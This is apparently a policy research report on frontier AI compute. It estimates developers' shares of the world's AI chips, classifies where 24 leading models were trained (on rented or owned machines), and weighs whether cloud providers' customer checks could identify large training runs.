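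Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of each final run by converting its operations into chip-hours and multiplying by an hourly price. On their assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million if the chips achieve a quarter of their peak speed and each costs $2 an hour. That is less than half a percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024.

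| Developer | Period | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is sensitive to one very uncertain estimate for its video model Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the cost of Hailuo experiments. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured spending, not operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs would make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

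These ratios matter for the design of a check. Egan and Heim expected a developer's total use to be two to four times the computation of the final run. MiniMax spent about four times as much on research and development as on final runs, Z.ai eight times as much and OpenAI ten times as much. Part of the gap arises because a company's research budget covers more than the work around one model, but a provider would see all of that work on the same account.

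In 2025, OpenAI's computing was divided about evenly between inference and research and development, so roughly 900,000 H100e went to research and development at the end of the year. No comparable estimate exists for its final training runs, which do not necessarily grow with the fleet. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, yet Epoch AI found that GPT-5, released that year, took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. The newest figure is for Anthropic, which spent at most 27 percent of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The rest included final runs, experiments, free use of its models and the company's own use of them.

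OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their machines, so they almost certainly did their final runs on rented ones. But Meta or SpaceXAI could own nine-tenths of its chips and still do a final run on the rented tenth. The rented share of final runs could therefore be well above or below 48 percent, and only records of individual runs can show which.

The H100e unit suits training best and is a weaker guide to how well a chip serves users. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing power.

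### The developers' share of the world total

The five developers used 6.1 million H100e, or 31 percent of the 20 million that vendors had sold by the end of 2025. Chips in operation are a better comparison, since the estimates for the five leave out uninstalled chips. If installation took one quarter, 16 million H100e were running and the five used 38 percent of them. If it took two quarters, only 12 million were running, and 6.1 million would be 51 percent. But a longer delay would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer working chips to give their laboratories, which lowers the total for the five to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47 percent.

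These figures support Epoch AI's rougher finding of May 2026 that the five had less than half. Epoch AI does not fully account for the rest, but thinks it probably goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and systems that generate images, work on biology, control robots or choose which posts and advertisements people see. It expects the frontier developers' share to rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

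A check on frontier developers would therefore apply to a minority of the world's AI chips. Of the five developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used about 18 percent of the world's working chips, rented most of their computing from other companies. If final runs take 5 to 10 percent of a developer's computing, as OpenAI's 2024 figures suggest, the final runs of all five used 2 to 4 percent of the world's working chips.

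A provider would have trouble identifying those runs from its billing records, because a customer of this size exceeds the threshold every day. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, running at full speed, would pass 10^25 operations in under two hours, so the chip-hour count that Egan and Heim propose does not show when a frontier run is under way. A provider would need other evidence, such as the pattern of traffic between chips or a statement from the developer.

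The method works better for customers that nobody is watching yet. About 10 million H100e were running outside the five at the end of 2025. Most of this capacity was committed to other work, and much of it was spread over sites too small for a frontier run. Still, a little-known developer could have rented enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations. A rule based on order size would catch that run if the developer rented the chips from one company.

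## Where named models were trained, 2020 to 2026

Estimates of chips in use cannot show where a particular training run took place, but public evidence is good enough to classify 24 leading models from developers outside China, from GPT-3 in 2020 to Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. Developers trained 13 on another company's machines and 11 on machines that they or their parent companies owned.

The list includes each year's leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, if the developer had one of frontier scale that year. OpenAI has two entries for 2026 because the evidence on GPT-5.5 is unusually good. From 2023 onward, the list leaves out models that outside estimates put well below 10^25 operations, such as Claude 2, Llama 2 and Mistral's first releases. The two versions of Llama 4 that Meta released probably fell below that threshold, but Behemoth,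 a larger version that Meta previewed and did not release, probably passed it.

### Grading the evidence

"Strong" evidence means the developer named the host or the chip owner in its own paper, public statement or model card (a description of the model that many developers publish at release). "Medium" means the host or a chipmaker announced it, or a news outlet reported the developer's statement. "Inferred" means press reports, analysts or the developer's usual choice of suppliers suggest a host. The grades cover only the evidence used here, and stronger evidence may exist for some inferred entries.

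The dates are release dates, and training can come much earlier. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, seven months before its release. DeepMind trained Gopher at the end of 2020 and published it a year later.

| Model | Released | Host or site | Chip owner | Separate companies? | Evidence |
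|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Microsoft cluster | Microsoft | Yes | Strong |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | Dec 2021 | Google, Georgia | Google | No | Strong |
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | Google, Oklahoma | Google | No | Strong |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | Microsoft Azure | Microsoft | Yes | Medium |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Nov 2022 | Microsoft Azure | Microsoft | Yes | Strong |
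| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | Microsoft Azure, Iowa | Microsoft | Yes | Strong |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Dec 2023 | Several Google data centers | Google | No | Strong |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Feb 2024 | Several Google data centers | Google | No | Strong |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | Mar 2024 | Amazon and Google clouds | Amazon, Google | Yes | Strong |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Microsoft Azure | Microsoft | Yes | Inferred |
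| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | Meta clusters | Meta | No | Strong |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | Jul 2024 | Rented cluster | A cloud company | Yes | Inferred |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | Aug 2024 | Oracle cloud | Oracle | Yes | Strong |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI | No | Strong |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Feb 2025 | Microsoft Azure | Microsoft | Yes | Strong |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Mar 2025 | Several Google data centers | Google | No | Strong |
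| Llama 4 (Meta) | Apr 2025 | Meta clusters | Meta | No | Strong |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Amazon and Google clouds | Amazon, Google | Yes | Inferred |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Apr 2026 | Meta data centers | Meta | No | Inferred |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Apr 2026 | Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Yes | Strong |
| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | Aug 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | No | Inferred |
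| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Sep 2026 | Stargate, Texas, probably Abilene | Oracle | Yes | Medium |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Sep 2026 | Anthropic's cloud suppliers | Chiefly Amazon and Google | Yes | Inferred |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Sep 2026 | Google data centers | Google | No | Inferred |

### Who moved from renting to owning

OpenAI has rented its training computers throughout this period. It wrote in the GPT-3 paper that its chips were part of a cluster provided by Microsoft, which had announced in May 2020 that it had built a machine with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI alone. (GPUs, most of them Nvidia's, are the most common type of AI chip.) OpenAI said it trained GPT-4 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and a Microsoft executive said in a speech that the model was made at a site west of Des Moines.

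Google has used its own chips for every leading model. Meta and xAI both changed from renting to owning. Meta's paper on OPT-175B lists 992 Nvidia A100s, and Microsoft announced in the same month that Meta had trained the model on Azure. By 2024 Meta was training Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s in clusters it had built for itself. In July 2024 Elon Musk wrote that xAI had contracted for 24,000 H100s from Oracle and trained Grok-2 on them, and that it was building its next cluster itself because that would be faster. xAI trained Grok 3 on that cluster, Colossus 1.

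In its Claude 3 model card, Anthropic named Amazon and Google as its hardware suppliers. The table's entries for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 5.5 rely on Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic rents nearly all its computing power. SpaceX and CoreWeave joined Amazon and Google as Anthropic's suppliers in 2026. The Opus 5.5 entry is less certain because Anthropic was due to start owning some TPUs that year.

The evidence for Mistral Large 2 is weaker. Mistral thanked CoreWeave and the French cloud company Scaleway for help with training in its paper on Mixtral, an earlier model, and thanked the operators of a public supercomputer in its first paper. It did not announce its own computing site until 2025, so it very probably rented the machines for Mistral Large 2.

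xAI is the only company in the table whose 2026 training site comes from an analyst. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which concluded that xAI had moved all its core training to Colossus 2. The bank attributes the move to Colossus 1's mix of roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In a run that uses all three types, the faster chips sit idle at every step until the slower ones finish. The article reports that xAI achieved 11 percent of the site's theoretical computing power, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google.

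The explanation is only partly convincing. H100s and H200s have the same peak speed and differ mainly in memory, so xAI could have trained on those 200,000 chips and used the GB200s for something else. The headline's claim that xAI couldn't train Grok at the site also conflicts with xAI's account of Grok 3. Still, the conclusion about Colossus 2 is plausible, since Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1. The bank did not link any version of Grok to Colossus 2, but Musk's company controls the chips at both sites, so an error about the site would not change the classification.

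### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives the clearest statement about any recent run. It says GPT-5.5 was trained at OpenAI's "flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas", on Oracle's cloud infrastructure and Nvidia's GB200 systems. Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building data centers with partners. OpenAI began using the site in summer 2025, when Oracle delivered the first racks. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* mentions early training and inference work there while construction continued.

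The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is somewhat weaker. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas for its largest training run so far. OpenAI has planned Stargate sites in several parts of Texas. Abilene is the most likely one because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 there a few months earlier.

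Two other accounts give the number of chips but not the location. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a similar number. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) refers to GPUs in its headline but "server racks" in its text. Racks cannot be right, because each holds 72 GPUs and 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. That is about 18 million H100 equivalents, nearly as much computing power as the world's chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

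A cluster of 100,000 such GPUs has the capacity of about 250,000 H100s, roughly a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted. If it lasted 90 days at a third of peak speed, the total would be:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second × 1/3 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10^26

That is 65 times the working threshold.

Where customers can use a model is a poor guide to where its developer trained it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model as available through Microsoft Azure, Amazon Bedrock and OpenAI's own service, but OpenAI trained it on Oracle's machines.

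### One model, several hosts

Developers build a model in stages that need different kinds of machines. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, needs the tightly linked cluster described earlier.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts can take much of the computing, but the machines that do it don't need a fast connection to the rest, because they only receive a new copy of the model from time to time and send back text. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters is a terabyte, while an attempt 10,000 words long is about 60 kilobytes. A developer can therefore produce attempts in a second data center, or in another company's.

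Synthetic data is even easier to produce elsewhere. The developer can use an existing model to generate training text for the new one months in advance, then copy the files over.

Meta wrote in the Llama 2 model card (2023) that it pre-trained the model on its own clusters but did some of the fine-tuning and evaluation on third-party cloud machines. Google trained the Gemini models across several data centers, all of which it owned. Anthropic did not say which stages of Claude 3's training ran at Amazon and which at Google.

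OpenAI's statement on GPT-5.5 does not break the training down into stages either, so Abilene may have hosted all of them or only the largest. Microsoft and CoreWeave were supplying OpenAI at the same time, and their machines could have run experiments or generated synthetic data for the model. For Astra, OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios, and those models could have run on chips anywhere.

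The table lists the host that the developer or its supplier named. If neither named one, it lists the likely host of the pre-training. For most entries, the choice of host doesn't affect whether the developer and the owner of the computers were separate. Claude 3, for example, had two hosts, and neither was Anthropic. Developers that own most of their chips and rent some are harder to classify. At the end of 2025, Meta was renting enough chips for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, so it could have done any stage of Muse Spark on rented machines, although its own fleet is far larger.

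Splitting the stages would also make a customer check harder. A provider that hosted only the reinforcement-learning attempts would see a workload that resembles ordinary inference, and its count of chip-hours would cover only part of the model's training. The need for one tightly linked cluster does much less to prevent such splitting in these later stages, which can be very large. xAI said in 2025 that it had used Colossus, then a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, for the reinforcement learning of Grok 4.

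### Counting the runs

The share of rented runs is almost the same whether or not the count includes inferred hosts.

| Release years | Rented, documented hosts only | Rented, inferred hosts included |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 2023 and 2024 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| 2025 and 2026 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| All years | 9 of 17 (53%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |

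"Documented" entries are those with strong or medium evidence. Four of the seven inferred entries are rented and three are in-house, so including them barely changes the rented share. That share would be 38 percent if all seven were in-house and 67 percent if all seven were rented. Either extreme is unlikely because the inferences about Google and OpenAI are close to certain. Removing the extra OpenAI entry for 2026 lowers the overall figures to 50 and 52 percent.

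Whether inferred runs are counted matters much more for 2026 alone. The two documented runs, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both used rented machines, so the rented share would be 100 percent if only documented runs counted. Including the four inferred runs makes it three of six, or 50 percent.

If inferred hosts are included, the share of models trained on rented computers appears to have fallen from about three-fifths before 2025 to a little under half since. Each group is small, and the latest share would have stayed above 60 percent if two of the models trained in-house had been trained on rented computers instead. The share fell because Meta and xAI stopped renting for their leading models, while OpenAI and Anthropic continued to rent.

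The share of the 24 models trained on rented machines depends heavily on which developers are in the list. All seven OpenAI models and all three from Anthropic were trained on rented machines, and all six from Google and DeepMind were trained on Google's, so the models are not 24 separate pieces of evidence. Of the five developers with a model in the list for 2026, two rent and three use their own or their parent company's machines. The count also gives GPT-3 the same weight as Astra, which may have taken 2,000 times as much computation to train. Weighting by computation would be better, but too few developers publish the figures.

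At least 21 of the 24 models were trained on hyperscalers' machines. Two of the other three are Grok models, and the third is Mistral Large 2, whose host could also have been a hyperscaler. These numbers give much more support to the careful version of the premise, that most frontier training happens at or with hyperscalers, than to the popular version, that most of it happens on rented machines, which they support only a little.

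Where anything is known about the rental terms, the provider had set aside a large cluster for one developer, as Microsoft did for GPT-3 and Oracle did for Grok-2 and GPT-5.5. There's no sign that any developer trained a model in the table on capacity ordered by the hour through an ordinary account.

### Why the record is getting thinner

Researchers used to publish details of their training runs as part of their research. DeepMind reported training Gopher on 4,096 TPUs for 920 hours in Google's Georgia data center, and Google reported training PaLM on 6,144 TPUs in Oklahoma. Both gave the location to estimate carbon emissions, which depend on the local electricity supply.

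Such details let outsiders check a developer's numbers. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, uses Llama 2 as an example of a well-documented one. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s for the largest version. Multiplying those hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed 40 percent efficiency gives 7.7 × 10^23 operations. The other route is to count the work itself, at six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text:

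6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10^23

The two results differ by less than a tenth.

OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, the hardware and the amount of computation, citing competition and safety. OpenAI mentioned Azure's role in the launch material and the acknowledgements. Google kept publishing reports, but with less detail. For Gemini 2.5 it gave the type of chip and the size of each group of linked chips, but not the total number of chips or their locations. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 was an exception, and even counted the hardware failures that interrupted the run. Meta then published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, while Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers asked about the delay.

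The main survey of this kind of disclosure is an annual index of 100 indicators by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Nine indicators concern computing, including the amount used in the final run, the type and number of chips, and the identity of the compute provider. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14.

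Part of the fall comes from the method. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and raised the standard for several, so the two years are not directly comparable. Companies also cooperated less: 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to collect the information themselves for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted reports the year before. But some of the loss is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its model's computation, energy use and emissions in 2024 but none of these in 2025.

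Companies disclose the name of their compute provider more readily than the amount of computing. Wan and colleagues found that nine companies named theirs. This is of limited help for frontier training, because the three companies with the highest overall scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, do not train models at that scale, and the frontier developers scored far lower. The 2025 edition asks for the compute provider, whereas earlier editions asked who owned the hardware. The answers can differ when one company owns the chips at a site and another operates them.

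Epoch AI's database of 3,731 models from all periods records the type of training chip for 32 percent of them and the number of chips for 23 percent. These percentages do not show a trend, because the database includes decades-old models and many small academic ones. It has fields for the type and number of chips and for the training time, but none for the company that hosted the run.

The remaining evidence of where models were trained comes increasingly from publicity. OpenAI named Abilene in a post about its building programme. xAI tied for the lowest score in the 2025 index, at 14 out of 100, but the location of Colossus is well known because Musk advertised it. Companies have reason to announce a giant new campus but little reason to announce that they trained a model on a cluster in an existing cloud region. Documented runs from recent years therefore probably overrepresent campuses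 built for one developer.

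## Companies that train on their own machines

Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) trained all 11 of the in-house models counted above. At these companies, management allocates chips to the AI laboratory, so outsiders have no contract to inspect. They rely on remarks to investors and estimates based on those remarks.

### How Google divides its chips

In April 2026 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, how he divides scarce computing capacity among the company's divisions. According to the transcript of Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), he starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train frontier models, because everything else the company does depends on them. He then considers long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud. He added that Cloud would have earned more that quarter if it could have met demand.

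In October he said on a podcast that DeepMind's frontier research gets capacity first, which can limit Cloud's near-term sales, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026) lists Search and YouTube next, then Cloud.

At an investor conference in March, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, described how her team helps allocate computing capacity (transcript in Alphabet, 2026). The team adds up demand from Google's own divisions and from Cloud customers, works out the cost of the computing, and asks what return each use should bring. It then tracks the results and considers moving capacity if demand turns out higher elsewhere. Google can move capacity easily because its own divisions mostly use the same kind of chip, the TPU.

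Cloud comes late in the order but gets a large share. Ashkenazi said that half or just over half of Google's machine-learning computing would go to Cloud in 2026, and the split was about even in 2025. That does not mean customers rent half of the chips, because Cloud also sells businesses access to Gemini, which is DeepMind's model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's work took about 35 percent of the Cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half at the end of 2025:

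0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46 percent

The same inputs give a rough division of all 3.4 million H100e that Google had in operation.

| Use of Google's working AI chips, end of 2025 | Share | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's research and Gemini in consumer products | 28% | 1.0 |
| Gemini sold to businesses through Cloud | 18% | 0.6 |
| Outside customers' own work, and other companies' models | 33% | 1.1 |
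| Advertising, YouTube and other internal uses | 21% | 0.7 |

So outside customers probably used about a third of Google's chips, or between a fifth and two-fifths given Epoch AI's range for the Cloud half. Adding a third of Google's chips to all of Microsoft's and Amazon's gives about 38 percent of the world total, within the 30 to 55 percent range from ownership figures alone. The 38 percent still favors the premise, because it includes chips that Microsoft and Amazon use themselves.

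These shares are uncertain, partly because Google's "half" could refer to power, money or computing capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes 40 percent of Google's computing. If Cloud does take half, only a tenth would be left for advertising, Search and the consumer chatbot.

Alphabet reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", mainly shared AI research. That is nearly 90 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development. Google also pays less per chip, because it designs its own and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI takes this as mild evidence that DeepMind used the equivalent of around 1 million Nvidia H100 chips for research and development.

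### Meta's laboratory and its advertising business

Meta Superintelligence Labs competes for chips with the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Those systems are also large neural networks that Meta trains on thousands of GPUs, and they support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year.

Meta's main disclosure about how it splits its spending is a remark in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", meaning everything except generative AI. Generative AI could still have received most of the AI spending. Suppose 70 percent of capital spending went to AI and 51 percent went to the core business. The 30 percent not spent on AI all belongs to the core business, so the core business's AI systems would account for only 21 percent. That leaves 49 percent for generative AI, which is 70 percent of the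 AI spending.

Analysts' figures are closer to an even split. Commentators on a mid-2025 podcast said recommendation systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the capacity Meta added that year to the laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", so top executives seem to decide how Meta divides its compute, as they do at Google.

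A single training run uses a small part of such a fleet. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, about 15 percent of its AI computing at the time. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. Knowing how many chips Meta owns, or even how many its laboratory has, would not reveal that such a run was under way.

### Amazon and Microsoft

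Most of Amazon's main in-house AI chips appear to serve one customer, Anthropic. Amazon had installed 1.4 million of these chips, called Trainium2, by early 2026, and they would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's estimated 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity, as Epoch AI thinks likely, Anthropic had about 58 percent of the chips. That left about two-fifths for Amazon's other customers and its own models.

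Microsoft's use is harder to classify because it runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on some of its machines. By Epoch AI's high estimate, this capacity is about 440,000 H100e, roughly an eighth of what Microsoft owns. Microsoft used to pass 20 percent of the revenue to OpenAI but has passed on none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, so this capacity now looks much like in-house use of a model that another company trained. Neither figure shows how much computing Microsoft or Amazon uses to train its own models.

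### Why xAI built in Memphis

xAI, founded in 2023, began as a renter. Epoch AI says it trained Grok-2 on 20,000 of the H100s it rented from Oracle. At $2 an hour each, those chips cost about $350 million a year.

xAI wanted five times as many chips in one place for its next model. In July 2024, Musk said xAI was building its own cluster because it would be faster, and the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 were running that September. Epoch AI estimates that a second 100,000 were online by February 2025, the month xAI released Grok 3. xAI later added 30,000 newer chips.

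The dates show that xAI built quickly, but not how long a cloud company would have taken. Few cloud companies could have filled the order, which equaled 40 percent of the chips that the neocloud CoreWeave had at the end of 2024.

Building was probably also cheaper than renting. Colossus took about $6 billion of capital spending in 2024, or $1 billion a year over six years, before electricity and staff. Renting the first 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would have cost $1.75 billion a year, and the $6 billion probably paid for much of the second 100,000 as well. The saving depended on keeping the chips in use for several years, and xAI had to raise the money first. The owner could also recover some of the cost by renting out the site, as SpaceX has since done with Anthropic.

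xAI started Colossus 2 the same way. About 110,000 GB200s were online there by October 2025, and as many again by April 2026.

### Owners that also rent

None of these companies relies entirely on its own machines. xAI probably kept its Oracle cluster after Colossus opened. Epoch AI infers from SpaceX's filings that xAI spent $1 billion to $2 billion on cloud computing in 2025, though the filings combine cloud spending with other infrastructure costs.

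Meta has gone much further. In 2025 it reportedly signed four large contracts for cloud capacity.

| Meta's supplier | Reported value | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | To the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | Six years | $1.6 billion |
| Oracle | $20 billion, not officially confirmed | Not reported | $3.3 billion if six years |
| Nebius | $3 billion | Five years | $0.6 billion |

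Little of this capacity was in use at first. In the first quarter of 2026, only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each provided more than a tenth of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the contract's full rate. If all four contracts ran at full rate and cost the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes, they would supply about 660,000 H100e. At the end of 2025, Meta's laboratory had about 890,000 H100e that Meta owned.

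Meta's laboratory may not get all of the machines Meta rents. Epoch AI assigns them to the laboratory for simplicity, but Meta's recommendation systems could use them instead. If the laboratory does get them, Meta may soon do a good part of its frontier work on other companies' computers, and the rented share of the five developers' computing will rise.

Microsoft's largest known rental is also from CoreWeave. CoreWeave doesn't name the customer that provided 72 percent of its revenue in 2025, but Epoch AI identifies it as Microsoft, which would put Microsoft's bill at about $3.7 billion. The customer's share fell to 45 percent in early 2026 because CoreWeave's other business grew, while the customer's annual rate of spending stayed about the same. These disclosures don't show whether Microsoft used the machines for its own models, for OpenAI or for other customers.

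Google's reason for renting is clearer. It rents from outside suppliers, including SpaceX, to meet demand from large customers, according to Statementdog's account of its July 2026 earnings call, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Futurum Group describes this capacity as a bridge until Google has built enough of its own, and S&P Global (2026) notes that it costs more than Google's own infrastructure. Google may rent partly because DeepMind gets priority on its chips, which leaves fewer for customers.

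A Google customer may therefore be using SpaceX's machines without dealing with SpaceX. Egan and Heim wanted providers to ask about this kind of subletting.

### Whose identity is there to check?

When DeepMind trains Gemini on Google's TPUs, a customer check would mean Google checking itself. Meta would also be checking itself on its own clusters, as would SpaceXAI when it uses Colossus 2. A customer check would reveal nothing new in any of these cases, which together cover nearly half of the leading models and about half of the five developers' computing power.

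Heim and colleagues reply that a company supplying itself should have the same duties as one supplying others. Their case rests on the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report large training runs, and companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about the size of Colossus 1 when it opened. Heim and colleagues wanted compute providers to keep records that the government could compare with the developers' reports. If these duties didn't cover internal use, a developer could avoid those records by moving a run to its own machines.

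That loophole would be easy to use. Meta and SpaceXAI have both owned and rented clusters, and Google routinely moves chips between divisions. A rule that covered only rented chips would cover the same TPU in some months and not in others, and the developers with the largest fleets could avoid the rule most easily.

The objection is that such a rule would in effect be a reporting duty on developers. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers, only two of which work when provider and developer are the same company. Google can secure DeepMind's models against theft, and it can keep records. It must already be measuring which business uses what, since Ashkenazi told investors that it allocates infrastructure costs between Cloud and its consumer businesses by consumption.

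The other two roles, verification and enforcement, need a second party. If Google compared DeepMind's report with Google's own logs, it would be checking its own statement. Google is also unlikely to cut off DeepMind, since Google's chief executive gives the division first claim on the chips. That leaves a duty to keep records and report large runs, much like the one the 2023 order placed directly on developers.

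The objection seems stronger, because calling Google a compute provider does not add anyone who could contradict Google. The best reply is that usage records are harder to fake than a report written for a regulator, because Google also uses them to divide costs, so a false entry could distort a division's results. But someone outside the company would still have to inspect the records, and a law addressed to developers could require the same records and inspection.

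Heim and colleagues are still right that the law should cover in-house training, and their preference for the broad term "compute provider" has a practical advantage. Google has begun selling TPUs to selected customers for use in their own data centers, and Pichai said in April that some of the buyers are frontier AI laboratories. A laboratory that runs those chips itself is no longer Google's cloud customer, so a rule written for sellers of cloud services would not cover it, but a rule for anyone who operates a large cluster would.

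## The largest AI sites

To enforce a rule on everyone who operates a large cluster, regulators would need a way to find those clusters, including ones whose owners don't sell computing to outsiders. Big sites are hard to hide because the cooling equipment for tens of thousands of chips usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a public database of 13 such sites, all in the United States. By late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

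About 38 percent of the computing power at the five largest sites is at sites that one company owns and another uses. Another 16 percent is at a site that only its owner uses, and the remaining 46 percent is at two sites used by both the owner and at least one other company. The rented share is therefore between 38 and 84 percent, and probably above half.

### Measuring a data center from outside

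According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI starts work on a site from a company announcement, news story, social media post or another database. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with Amazon's known campus in Indiana. A warehouse can look much like a data center from above, but it lacks the rows of cooling units, line of backup generators and electrical substation.

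Permits provide some of the missing information. A company normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit documents give the number and size of the generators. The documents may also include blueprints and name the building's owner. The generators can often supply a site's full load, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites.

Cooling equipment gives another estimate of power, because the electricity that computers use turns into heat:

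IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The researchers estimate a cooling unit's capacity mainly from the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts.

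The researchers then convert IT power into a number of chips, as they did for OpenAI's total. If they don't know the type of chip, they assume the owner installed the type it had recently been acquiring.

The method can produce large errors when someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it mistook one kind of cooling unit for another. Its own analysis suggests that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling, so for those Epoch AI relies on permits, company statements and the date the roof went on.

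The database covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are American, most opened in 2024 or later, and many sites under 100 megawatts are missing. The site data are not fully independent of the ownership estimates discussed earlier, because Epoch AI derived its figure for xAI's chips from its analysis of xAI's sites, and its figure for Amazon's chips partly from site analysis.

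### Who owns and who uses each site

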